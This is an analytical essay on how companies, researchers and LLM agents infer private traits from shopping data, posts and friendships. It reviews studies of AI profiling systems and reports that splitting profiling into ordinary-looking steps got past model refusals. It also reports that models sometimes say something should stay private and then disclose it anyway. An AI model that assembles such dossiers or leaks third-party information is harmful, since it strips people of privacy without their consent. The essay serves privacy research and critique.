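The most repeated example of a company making such predictions is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (The New York Times, 2012), the reporter Charles Duhigg described how Target, an American chain of department stores, tried to identify pregnant customers before its competitors did. Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, began with the store's baby-shower registry, where women had disclosed their due dates, and looked at how their purchases changed as the date approached. For example, women on the registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Pole found about 25 products that, taken together, let him give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He applied this method to every regular female shopper in Target's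 national database and got a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

Most of this account came from Pole himself, who had also described the project at a conference. The famous part is an anecdote about a man who walked into a Target near Minneapolis to complain that the store was sending his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father said his daughter was due in August.

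Duhigg heard about the conversation from an employee who took part in it, and the article doesn't establish that Pole's model had chosen the coupons. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but wouldn't say which. Eric Siegel, who runs the conference where Pole spoke and had pointed Duhigg to the talk, calls the link between the model and the mailing unsubstantiated in a book excerpt republished in Piatetsky (2014), *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* Piatetsky adds that Target disguised its baby offers among advertisements for things like lawnmowers, so a father would hardly notice them. This objection holds only if the mailing was sent after Target began disguising the offers, which the article suggests it did only after some women reacted badly to early mailings.

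A better objection is that one correct guess doesn't show how many were wrong. *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020) points out that coupons sent at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers, and that the fathers of girls who received nothing had no reason to complain. Judging the model requires its precision and recall, and the article gives neither. Its figure of an 87% chance of pregnancy is a Target employee's illustration about a fictional shopper, Jenny Ward, who buys cocoa-butter lotion, a large bag, supplements and a blue rug. If 3% of female shoppers are pregnant at any time, reaching 87% would take clues with a combined likelihood ratio of more than 200, and four purchases are unlikely to be that informative.

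The statistician Kaiser Fung, quoted in *Big Data* (Harford, 2014), suspects that Target mixed its coupons simply because it knew that many of the recipients weren't pregnant. That would make commercial sense, since a wasted coupon costs very little. A retailer can profit from a model that is wrong most of the time, provided it wastes a smaller share of coupons than mailing them to everyone would.

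Harford also gives a reason to expect such models to become less accurate over time. Google once tracked influenza by counting searches that tended to rise with it, without knowing why they rose. The method worked well for several winters, then overestimated the spread of flu-like illness by almost a factor of two. A likelihood ratio based on this year's shopping or Facebook pages may be wrong next year.

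### Language models on free text

Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers whose traits they knew, and Target needed its baby registry. Someone using a large language model needs neither, because the model has already learned many correlations from its training text. They can paste in a person's posts and ask it to infer sensitive traits.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) measured how well language models infer personal attributes from online comments. In their opening example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The comment names no place, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, recognised the turn as a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. For the main test, the researchers sampled 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They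 asked nine models to infer each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

GPT-4's first guess at a personal trait was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. Two of the researchers spent about 112 hours in total labelling the profiles, at an estimated cost of $2,250. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. After a commercial anonymisation tool removed the places, dates, ages and organisations it detected in the posts, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time.

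The 85% measures GPT-4 against what the researchers concluded from reading the posts, because nobody asked the Reddit users for the truth. The researchers also kept only the 1,066 of 1,184 labels about which they were at least "quite certain". The figure therefore shows how often GPT-4 agrees with careful human readers when the posts contain enough for those readers to reach a conclusion, not the chance that it can work out a random Reddit user's income. This limitation doesn't affect the comparison of costs, which may be the more important result for privacy. A stranger could always have spent 13 minutes reading somebody's comments, but few people were worth that much effort.

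None of the eight attributes is a belief or an illness, although income comes close to being sensitive. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied political alignment, which many people keep private. They collected comments from about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum, and asked GPT-4o to name each user's party. To see whether small clues add up, they separated political comments from the rest and combined each user's comments in one forum into a single text.

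When the model guessed a user's party from one non-political text, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.61, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Combining the guesses for each user, using only the texts where the model's own confidence ratings were highest, raised the score to 0.80. On a second site, Debate.org, where users stated their party themselves, the same method reached only 0.69. Texts about religion, science and health revealed a user's party more often than texts about sport, music, fashion or films.

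This setting makes prediction easier. Half of the users belonged to each party, so the problem of rare traits didn't arise, and the Reddit users were popular enough among fellow partisans that they probably held strong views. A less enthusiastic voter's party would presumably be harder to predict.

Models also rely on mistaken correlations. Unlike the Reddit researchers, Zaman and Garimella (2026) had users' own answers to compare with a model's guesses. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

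The model misidentified half of the women as men, got the nationality of about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerian users wrong, often labeling them British or American, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. The researchers found that its explanations treated technical subjects as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American and contemporary interests as young. In Bayesian terms, the model applied likelihood ratios from its training text to a population where they were wrong. These errors give a Nigerian woman who writes software some privacy, but they also leave her with a false profile.

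### Tracing a guess to the posts behind it

A user who learns that a model can guess her income will want to know which posts revealed it. Models readily generate explanations, but the posts they cite may not be the ones that mattered. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a profiler that records its sources.

1. The software stores each post as a separate file.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the posts and extracts entities and the relationships between them, such as a link between the user and "limited income". Together these form a graph, in which every item keeps a link to the post it came from.
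3. For each attribute, the software retrieves the relevant part of the graph. GPT-4o makes a prediction and must cite the items it relied on.
4. The software follows the links from those items back to the original posts.

Khan and colleagues tested this on 269 artificial profiles with the same eight attributes, and on 208 real Reddit users, for whom they predicted only age and sex. The method succeeded on 86.7% of the artificial cases and 84.6% of the real ones. Giving GPT-4o all of the posts at once, as Staab and colleagues did, reached 88.7% on the artificial profiles. The gap was wider on real users for whom every method returned an answer. There, the simpler approach reached 94.8%, compared with 85.3% for Khan and colleagues' method, so keeping track of the sources lowered accuracy. The scoring was lenient, and counted the right country as a success when the true answer was a city.

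Among the real users, the posts behind a typical prediction made up only about 3% of a person's history, or roughly a dozen of the 450 comments each user had written on average. To check that these posts mattered, the researchers chose 30 users whose traits the system had guessed correctly, deleted the cited posts and rebuilt the graph. The success rate fell from 100% to 73.3%, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random posts.

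The cited posts do matter, but nearly three quarters of the guesses stayed the same without them. Khan and colleagues explain that long posting histories repeat themselves, so when one clue is removed, another can take its place. One artificial user had mentioned part-time work, student life and a tight budget, and the system inferred a low income. After the researchers removed the cited posts, it guessed a medium income instead. For most of the real users, a single round of deletions would not have changed the guess.

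These tests mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, so the figures probably understate what an attacker could do today. Even with newer models, though, a small error rate can still produce many false positives when a trait is rare. The evidence is strongest for predicting age, sex and location, and much weaker for faith and health. Other researchers have tested agents that investigate a person in several steps, or have predicted traits from a person's friends instead of their own words.

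### Whether a prediction breaches privacy

Many statisticians would say that nothing described so far breaches anyone's privacy, except perhaps collecting the data in the first place. This argument became public during a dispute over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau had decided to protect people's answers with differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to published figures so that they come out nearly the same whether or not any one person is included. Kenny and colleagues, who were critics of the system, used the protected figures to guess the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The guesses were about as accurate as those based on the 2010 census, and the critics concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

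Ten specialists, including three of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). Their example is Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical research has established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. The research was complete before he was born and contains nothing about him. They argue that to call this conclusion a violation of his privacy would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

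This argument is strong because the prediction about Mr S would be the same if he had refused to answer every questionnaire in his life. A conclusion that doesn't depend on his record can hardly have leaked from it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on the census, points out that every general finding, including the one about smoking, would violate privacy if the test were instead whether a publication lets people know more about him than they did before. No agency could publish a useful statistic and pass that test.

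Bun and colleagues also stress that the guess depends on the facts used to make it. If a voter moves to another neighbourhood, the same method may assign her a different race. They conclude that the prediction describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity rather than anything about the individual.

One can accept learning a correlation but object to how it is later used. Pole learned that unscented lotion is associated with pregnancy from women who had told the store they were pregnant through its registry, and the finding exposed none of them. Scoring a particular shopper was a separate act. It used her receipts, which existed only because she had bought things, and led the store to send her mail. Differential privacy could have protected the women on the registry, but not the shopper, because her data were never part of the statistics. Kosinski and colleagues warn that companies,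 governments or even Facebook friends could apply such predictions to large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge.

Bun and colleagues explicitly count both learning the predictor and applying it to an individual smoker as innocent. That was fair for their question, which was whether the Census Bureau had revealed anybody's answers, because guessing race from a surname reveals none. Outside that dispute, their claim that the prediction is not about the individual is much less convincing. A credit score also changes when the facts behind it change, but it is still about the person being scored.

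How much an inference reveals also depends on its accuracy. Mr S has only a raised risk of cancer and may never develop it. Han and Wang argue in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that reasoning from other people's records could disclose an individual's private information if it is accurate enough, even though differential privacy assumes that such reasoning is harmless. If a model were right 99% of the time about who had a certain illness, people with the illness would take little comfort in knowing that this was only an inference.

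The two sides agree on more than the title of the 2021 statement suggests. Bun and colleagues accept that outsiders can learn what is probably true of Mr S, and that differential privacy isn't meant to prevent this. Their example also assumes that somebody already knows he smokes, so it doesn't address any objection he might have to how they found out. Their opponents have to concede that discovering a correlation wrongs nobody, that withdrawing one's own record from a study wouldn't help, and that applying a correlation to a named person is often welcome, as when a doctor warns Mr S about his lungs.

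Anyone who objects to prediction therefore has to specify who is predicting, from which facts and for what purpose. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has made a similar argument against laws that protect only listed kinds of sensitive data. No one can now control the correlations, since they are in published research and in every large language model. Nadine can have some influence only over who holds the facts about her and what they may do with a guess.

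## What friends and relatives reveal about a person

Nadine can choose not to mention her radios online, but she can't stop Paul from disclosing their friendship. He might name her in a photo caption, leave his friends list public, or let an app copy his phone contacts.

People also seem to guard their connections less than other personal information. *Analysis of publicly disclosed information in Facebook profiles* (Farahbakhsh, Han and colleagues, 2017) examined the public parts of 479,000 randomly chosen profiles, collected in 2012. Friend lists were public on 62.7% of the profiles and birthdays on only 2.9%. The researchers infer that users saw no privacy problem in exposing their connections. However, Facebook's default settings explain part of the gap, because they showed birthdays only to friends.

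A friend list reveals a lot about its owner because connected people tend to resemble each other, a pattern called homophily. People choose friends who share their interests, schools and workplaces bring similar people together, and friends influence one another. Someone guessing a trait from a friend list needs to know how strong the resemblance is, but not which of these causes produced it. Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010), in *You Are Who You Know*, measured this resemblance among Facebook users in New Orleans. Friends were 53 times as likely as random pairs to list the same high school, but only 1.9 times as likely to list the same political views.

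### A vote among friends

The simplest way to use homophily is to look at the friends who have disclosed a trait and guess that the person shares whatever most of them have. Suppose Nadine hides her politics, but four of the five friends who show theirs support the left. An observer would guess that she does too.

Suppose also that voters split evenly between left and right, and that each friend independently has a 70% chance of sharing Nadine's side. Each left-wing friend then multiplies the odds that she is on the left by 70/30, and each right-wing friend divides them by 70/30. Her one right-wing friend cancels out one of the four left-wing friends, so the odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If each friend had only a 55% chance of sharing her side, the probability would be 65%.

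The same assumptions show how often a majority vote would be right for people in general:

| Chance that a friend shares the trait | One friend known | Five known | Eleven known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% (unrelated to friendship) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A vote is therefore unreliable when few friends have disclosed the trait or the person's circle is mixed, and useless when friendship is unrelated to the trait. The figures for eleven friends are also too high for most real groups. If all eleven know each other from one Quaker meeting, their politics probably overlap for that reason, so together they provide less evidence than eleven unconnected friends would.

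Majority votes also miss rare traits. If one resident in 1,000 is a Quaker and three of Nadine's 30 visible friends are, a majority vote would classify her as a non-Quaker. But 10% of her friends are Quakers, which is 100 times the usual share. A better method compares the share among her friends with the expected share.

Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to estimate people's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends for a class on internet law and ethics. According to *‘Too much information’* (Marcus, 2009), they analysed 4,080 profiles of the university's students and alumni and found that the percentage of friends who were gay men was 3 to 18.3 times as high for gay men as for straight men. They fitted a formula that estimated a man's orientation from this percentage, using men who had stated their orientation on Facebook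 (1,544 straight, 33 gay and 21 bisexual). The method worked less well for women and bisexual people.

The students then tried the program on men who had not stated their orientation on Facebook. DaniWeb's *Does the Internet Know You're Gay?* reports that it correctly identified all ten men whom the students privately knew to be gay. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because a program that labelled every man gay would also have got all ten right. If the students' program wrongly labelled 5% of the 1,544 straight men as gay, it would flag 77 of them and at most 33 gay men, so at least seven in ten of the men it flagged would be straight. The ten were also out to at least some classmates, and may have had more openly gay friends than a man who had told nobody. The students' instructor, Hal Abelson, told ABC News that they couldn't meet rigorous scientific standards within the limits of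 a class.

### Recovering a group from a few members

Mislove and colleagues looked beyond a person's direct friends. People who share an attribute sometimes form a cluster, with many friendships inside it and few to the outside. The researchers' method starts with some known members of a group and repeatedly adds the person who most increases the concentration of friendships inside it, relative to chance. It stops when adding anyone else would lower that figure.

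"You Are Who You Know" (2010) tested a method for inferring people's attributes from their friendships. It used the Facebook friendships of 1,220 undergraduates at Rice University in 2008 and checked the results against the university's directory. Each student belonged to one of nine residential colleges. Given 20% of a college's members, the method found more than 80% of the others, and more than 95% of the people it named were members. Rice assigns students to colleges at random, so the members had mostly become friends by living together rather than by seeking out people like themselves.

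The method recovered students' year of entry well but could not recover their majors, although friends shared a major 2.3 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 2.0 times for year of entry. There were 52 majors and only seven years of entry, so most of a student's friends probably had a different major, and students in the same major didn't form a cluster.

The method worked even less well for hobbies and tastes. In the New Orleans data on about 63,000 people, the researchers found 7,203 groups of at least 15 users with the same profile entry. Only 92 of these groups (1.2%) were clustered enough for the method to have much chance, and groups based on something like a favourite film generally weren't. Given a quarter of the members of those 92 groups, the method found about 75% of the rest, but only 35% of the people it picked were listed as members. The true share was probably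 higher, because the researchers counted anyone who had left the entry blank as a mistake.

This evidence suggests that Nadine's friends are more likely to reveal that she attends a Quaker meeting, where the same people see each other every week, than that she is interested in radios, which she can pursue alone.

Mislove and colleagues concluded that people who want to keep an attribute private must hide their friend lists as well. About 30% of users in the two networks had closed their profiles to the researchers, but only about 5% had closed their friend lists. Hiding a list is only a partial defence, because a Facebook friendship is mutual, and anyone who can see Paul's list can find Nadine on it.

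### People who never joined

A shadow profile is data about a person that a platform compiles from what other people provide. The idea became widely known in 2013, when a bug at Facebook exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users to their friends. As Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* recounts, some users then noticed that Facebook had phone numbers they had never supplied. It had taken the numbers from contact lists their friends had uploaded.

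Sarigöl, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, asked what a platform could infer about people who had no account. Such inferences are hard to check because these people are missing from the data. To test them, David Garcia's 2017 study used old records from Friendster, a social network that launched in 2002 and closed in 2015. He picked a date and treated everybody who joined after it as a non-user. He then predicted their traits from friends who were already members, and checked the predictions against the profiles the newcomers later wrote.

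In *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, Garcia used the first 20 million Friendster accounts, 3 million of which had public profile information, to predict marital status and sexual orientation better than chance. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members disclosed their own details. Some clues did not depend on friends being alike. For example, gay men were more likely to be friends with other gay men, but also with women.

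In a second study, he predicted where people lived before they joined Twitter. He studied 1,017 users and 68,447 of their contacts, using only friends who had posted from Twitter's mobile app, which he took as a sign that they had shared their contact lists. The predictions were far better than a baseline, and most accurate for people with many such friends.

All of these "non-users" eventually joined, and those who joined Friendster published the facts that Garcia was predicting. People who stay away from social networks on principle may have friends who disclose less, or who are less like them. Garcia says his results show only that platforms could build such profiles, not that they are doing so. He deliberately kept his predictions general, so we can't tell from his accuracy figures how well a company with more data and fewer scruples would do.

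A platform can also guess which non-members are friends. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, combined the friendships among a site's members with the members' email contacts, and could often tell whether two non-members known to the same member also knew each other. If Nadine and Paul both avoid a site, it might still connect them after a mutual friend uploads an address book.

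### What contacts' posts contain

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, tried to find the upper limit on what friends' posts reveal. They collected about 30.9 million posts from 927 people who tweeted in English and from the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most often. They measured how much of a person's new writing repeated sequences of words from earlier posts, and used this to estimate how often an ideal algorithm could guess the person's next word. They didn't test whether the posts could predict personal traits.

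Given someone's own earlier posts, the algorithm would be right about 53% of the time. Posts from eight or nine contacts were just as useful. When the researchers extrapolated to an unlimited number of contacts, the highest possible accuracy was 60.8%, or 64.0% with the person's own posts included. These figures are the basis for their much-repeated claim that a platform can get 95% of the achievable accuracy from someone's contacts alone.

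The 95% figure overstates how much friends reveal. When the researchers replaced each person's contacts with strangers, the ceiling on prediction accuracy was still 51.2%, which is 80% of the maximum, because people writing in English use many of the same phrases and talk about the same news. Real contacts raised it by about 10 points, and the person's own posts by another three. Friends therefore supplied roughly three quarters of the predictability that strangers couldn't. The study measured how predictable a person's words were, and it doesn't show how much of that predictability concerns private matters such as faith or health.

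The researchers suggest that someone could be profiled this way without ever using the platform, but they identified each person's contacts from that person's own tweets. For someone who had never joined, the platform would have to identify the contacts another way, such as from phone contacts uploaded by other users. The researchers also acknowledge that friends might post differently after a person left.

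It is uncertain how well these results apply today. The main experiments cover Facebook, Friendster and Twitter as they were in 2014 or earlier, and two of them relied on students at a single university. Many people now use social media mainly to watch strangers, and the strangers someone follows probably reveal different things than their friends do. Outsiders may infer less than these researchers did, while a company that holds people's messages, contacts and locations could infer more. Evidence on the most sensitive traits is especially thin. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a 2018 systematic review, found only seven studies that inferred sexual orientation, only two of which used network data.

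### Consent and interdependent privacy

Companies normally ask for consent from one person at a time, but people can expose friends and relatives who were never asked. Someone can do this by disclosing information about a friend, for instance by uploading the friend's phone number or a group photograph. Someone can also disclose something only about themselves, such as their politics, which can change what others are able to guess about their friends and relatives.

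Giving Nadine a say over the photograph seems reasonable, and some people would want one, but it would be absurd to give her a say over whether Paul mentions his own politics, even though that might reveal just as much about her. Garcia compares the problem to climate change because nobody can solve it alone, and suggests collective remedies such as international data cooperatives.

One person's privacy depends on what other people decide to share, which researchers call interdependent privacy. Relatives are the clearest case. A person can stop seeing a friend, but if their sister sends a DNA sample to a testing company, the result reveals part of their genome too. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that publishing the name of someone's spouse can reveal that person's sexual orientation. In the best-known breach of interdependent privacy, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained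 Facebook data about people who had agreed to take a survey and also about their friends, who hadn't.

People now share information about others when they use chatbots. One journalist, for example, pasted in other people's WhatsApp messages to get help with an article. In *IDP-Bench*, Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify the other people whose information is being shared. They gave eight open models 97 short scenarios in which someone was about to share something like a group chat, a calendar or a contact list. The models had to answer questions such as whose information it mainly was, who else it concerned, whether several people co-owned it, and whether sharing it would be appropriate.

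Six of the eight models recognised co-ownership more than 90% of the time. But the correct answer to that question was always yes, and the correct answer on whether sharing was appropriate was always no, so a model could have got full marks on both without reading the scenarios. Naming the other people affected is a better test, because a model can't succeed by giving the same answer every time. Seven of the eight models scored below 74% on it, and the best reached about 80%. The two largest models from Alibaba's Qwen family correctly called the sharing inappropriate 91% to 96% of the time, but named the other people affected only 61% to 73% of the time.

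All eight models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. The largest Qwen model also wrote the scenarios that it and the others were tested on. The researchers only asked the models questions about these scenarios and gave them nothing to send, but in an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, a model's answers about privacy didn't reliably predict what it did when carrying out a user's instructions. An assistant might say that a colleague's illness should stay private, and then include it in the minutes of a meeting.

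## How AI agents assemble a profile from public traces and conversations

Traces of Nadine's radios, swims, faith and friendship with Paul are on different websites. An LLM agent, a language model that can search, read pages and take several steps towards a goal, can find them in minutes and work out that they concern the same woman.

AI agents rely on the same rare combinations, correlations and friendships as earlier methods, but they make these clues much cheaper to collect. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues write in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026) that cost has always protected privacy online, because "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". Some writers call this protection practical obscurity.

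Much of the work of assembling a profile used to be finding pages, since each discovery suggests new searches, and reading them, since most of what people post is irrelevant. Somebody also had to work out which pages were about the same person. For example, a woman named Nadine may give her age as 43 in one post and 45 in another written two years later, and a different Nadine in the same town may sell houses.

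### Four roles and a loop

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that profiles the person behind a pseudonymous account. Its structure is borrowed from offender profiling, in which police specialists divide the work of inferring a suspect's characteristics from behaviour. AutoProfiler gives each of four LLM agents one part of the work.

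1. The Strategist chooses the next action, which can be to collect more posts, infer facts from them, refine the profile or finish.
2. The Retriever collects the account's next ten posts or comments, with their context, through the platform's official interface.
3. The Extractor lists the personal facts in that batch. It gives each one a type, a value, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and the evidence for it, and can suggest up to three values when the evidence is unclear.
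4. The Summarizer merges the new facts into the profile, removing duplicates and resolving contradictions.

The Strategist then checks the updated profile and starts another round if any posts remain. Only the Strategist and the Summarizer keep the profile from one round to the next. The other two agents work only on the current batch, so the system can process more than 1,500 comments by one person without exceeding the amount of text a model can handle at once.

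Staab and colleagues asked models for eight fixed attributes, but AutoProfiler records anything personal it comes across. In an example Du and colleagues invented to resemble real posts, a man shopping for a car worries about fitting comfortably into a Miata, a small sports car, which hints at his height.

To test whether dividing the work among agents helps, the researchers masked the names, places, organisations and numbers in tweets from 220 Twitter accounts. They then asked GPT-4 to use the inferred profiles to name the public figures among the account holders. It named 72% of them when the Extractor worked alone and 92% when all four agents worked together, while the cost per person rose from $0.23 to $0.59. The improvement is more informative than the percentages themselves, which are a poor guide to results for ordinary people because GPT-4 already had a good deal of information about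 the targets and the researchers told it that they were famous.

On 300 artificial profiles with known answers, AutoProfiler running on GPT-4 inferred people's occupations correctly 95% of the time, compared with 74% for Staab and colleagues' method, which gives the model all the text at once. For sex, the two were almost equal, at 94% and 93%. AutoProfiler's reading in small batches probably helped more with occupation because clues to a job tend to be scattered, while one remark often reveals a person's sex. Replacing a tenth of each person's comments with somebody else's reduced accuracy only slightly.

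### Many facts and few names

A more realistic test used 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments, or roughly 36,000 words. AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 facts about each user. Only 0.2% of these facts were explicit identifiers, and fewer than 5% of the users had revealed any, so software that deletes names and phone numbers would have left the profiles almost intact.

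Du and colleagues checked 1,000 of the inferences by hand, and counted one as correct only if two researchers independently agreed. Every fact that the system had given a confidence score of 4 or 5 passed, and those made up more than 98% of the total. As in Staab and colleagues' study, however, nobody checked the facts with the users, so if a man had lied about his age on Reddit, the researchers would have counted the false age as correct.

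They then tried to identify the ten users with the most identifying profiles. Entering the inferred facts into LinkedIn's search filters left fewer than five candidates for each. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender narrowed the results to a single LinkedIn profile, and its owner's age and language also matched. That user's Reddit posts had revealed their marital status and a past family trauma, so anyone who made the match could have linked those details to a name.

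These ten were the most exposed 4% of a group of heavy posters. Because LinkedIn is an incomplete dataset, a single match there could be the wrong person, although the extra matches on age and language make that less likely.

Du and colleagues scored each type of fact for how sensitive it is and how easily it identifies someone, then averaged the scores for each user. Users with a high average on one scale tended to have a low average on the other. The researchers conclude that people who discuss sensitive matters tend to avoid identifying details, while people who are more open about their identity reveal less that is sensitive. If so, many users already protect themselves sensibly, for example by not revealing both their illness and their job.

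However, averages can produce this pattern even if nobody is being careful. Suppose a job title scores 8 for identifying someone and 3 for sensitivity, and an illness scores 3 and 8. Someone who reveals one fact of each kind averages 5.5 on both scales, and so does someone who reveals fifty of each. The averages depend on the proportion of each kind of fact, not the number, and a higher proportion of one kind means a lower proportion of the other. Someone who posts a lot could therefore reveal many facts of both kinds and still have moderate averages.

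AutoProfiler works on only one platform at a time, and only on people who post a lot, so the figure of 86 facts doesn't describe the typical Reddit user. The researchers argue, reasonably, that a privacy attack matters even if it succeeds only against a small group.

### Starting from a name

An employer or a stalker often already knows the target's name and can search for everything else. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what such a search can uncover into three tiers, called the PrivacyIceberg.

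- **Stated:** a page gives the fact outright, such as an email address or a link to a personal profile.
- **Inferred within one source:** the text implies the fact, as when a commuter's complaint about a hook turn places them in Melbourne.
- **Synthesised across sources:** the conclusion appears in no single source and depends on combining several.

Their worked example of the third tier is a student who posts a screenshot of a paper acceptance email from a security conference. The student has hidden the identifying details but adds that this is their first paper. In an unrelated post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city it came from, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and affiliations, so an agent can look for papers from that university and find a name. This inference could be wrong,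 because it assumes that the student is the paper's first author and that the university had only one paper accepted.

To measure how much an agent could find, Chen and colleagues built a system called IcebergExplorer and ran it on 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference. It started with only each person's name and affiliation. In each round, a model writes search queries and scores the resulting short extracts for relevance, novelty and likely value. It reads the promising pages, checks that they concern the right person, and adds, updates or deletes entries in the profile. It then looks for gaps to guide the next searches and for conclusions that connect entries from different sources.

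| Method | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o from memory | 4 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with web search | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |

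The version that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3 per person. It led the human experts partly because the comparison counted facts. An expert may note only someone's degree and job, while the software records each award and online account as a separate fact. The experts made no mistakes, while the software's 96 facts, at 93% accuracy, include about seven false ones.

Accuracy varied widely by kind of fact and by model. Chen and colleagues sorted the results into 17 categories of personal information. In one category, GPT-4o was right every time and Gemini 98% of the time, but Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder was right only 40% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 21%. A profile that is 79% accurate overall can therefore contain a category in which most entries are false. The largest groups of facts concerned accomplishments and online accounts, which are relatively easy to confirm, but the system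 also found many facts about careers and relationships.

The researchers chose academics because academic work leaves so much public data. They then repeated the test on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. IcebergExplorer, this time with GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers judged 92% of the facts about themselves correct. Their judgments are better evidence of accuracy than an outside checker's, because people know the truth about themselves and an outside checker can only compare a claim with other public pages. However, only 70% of the web pages the system cited passed the volunteers' check. Chen and colleagues describe the exposure they measured as a potential upper bound, since half of their main participants were scholars.

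One volunteer had a personal homepage that linked to a public account about their hobbies. Many posts were tagged at cafés around the volunteer's workplace in one city, and the weekend posts regularly came from another. The volunteer reviewed expensive restaurants in both cities. IcebergExplorer inferred the weekly journey between the cities, the location of the family home, and a rough level of disposable income. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked, since no single post had revealed any of it.

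Three quarters of the volunteers found information that somebody had published without their consent. Universities and employers publish award lists, newsletters and staff pages for harmless reasons, and the people they mention usually can't delete them.

The companies' safeguards did little to stop IcebergExplorer. Google's Deep Research, a product that writes long reports from web searches, refused to profile any of the 30 academics. Inside IcebergExplorer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only about 3% of the time. Even when the researchers instructed the models to refuse privacy-related tasks, the highest refusal rate at any stage was about 7%. Individual steps, such as rating the relevance of a paragraph, look like ordinary office work and are harder to recognise as profiling than a direct request to profile a stranger.

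### Agents against professional investigators

Paleka and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could answer the questions a suspicious spouse or employer would ask, which counting facts doesn't show. They hired three professional investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, and gave them and the agent the same 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers. The questions covered family ties, romantic relationships, homes and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services, according to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news report on the study.

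The investigators spent about four hours on each volunteer and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly, including 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer.

The sample was only seven people. The rules also kept the investigators from interviewing witnesses or visiting places, as they normally would, so the result applies only to online research. Even so, the price difference is so large that it would probably persist in a fairer comparison. Investigating 1,000 people to the 55% standard would cost about $284,000 with the investigators and $16,000 with the agent.

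The larger part of the study covered about 140 volunteers. The agent started with each volunteer's name and enough information to distinguish them from others with the same name. It then wrote a dossier on each person. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs and completed a questionnaire rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that a human specialist could do it.

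Thirty hours at the investigators' rate would cost about $2,200. But most people have never investigated anyone, so the volunteers' estimate is much weaker evidence of the cost than the direct comparison. The 50 or so who didn't finish the questionnaire may also have had less interesting dossiers.

About 80% of those who finished saw at least one fact they thought would have been extremely hard to find. The median number of surprising findings was 11. Some were the volunteers' secrets. In one case, the agent worked out the dates of two romantic relationships and showed that they overlapped, which the volunteer said exposed an affair they thought they had hidden well. The agent also found home addresses, past travel and anonymous accounts.

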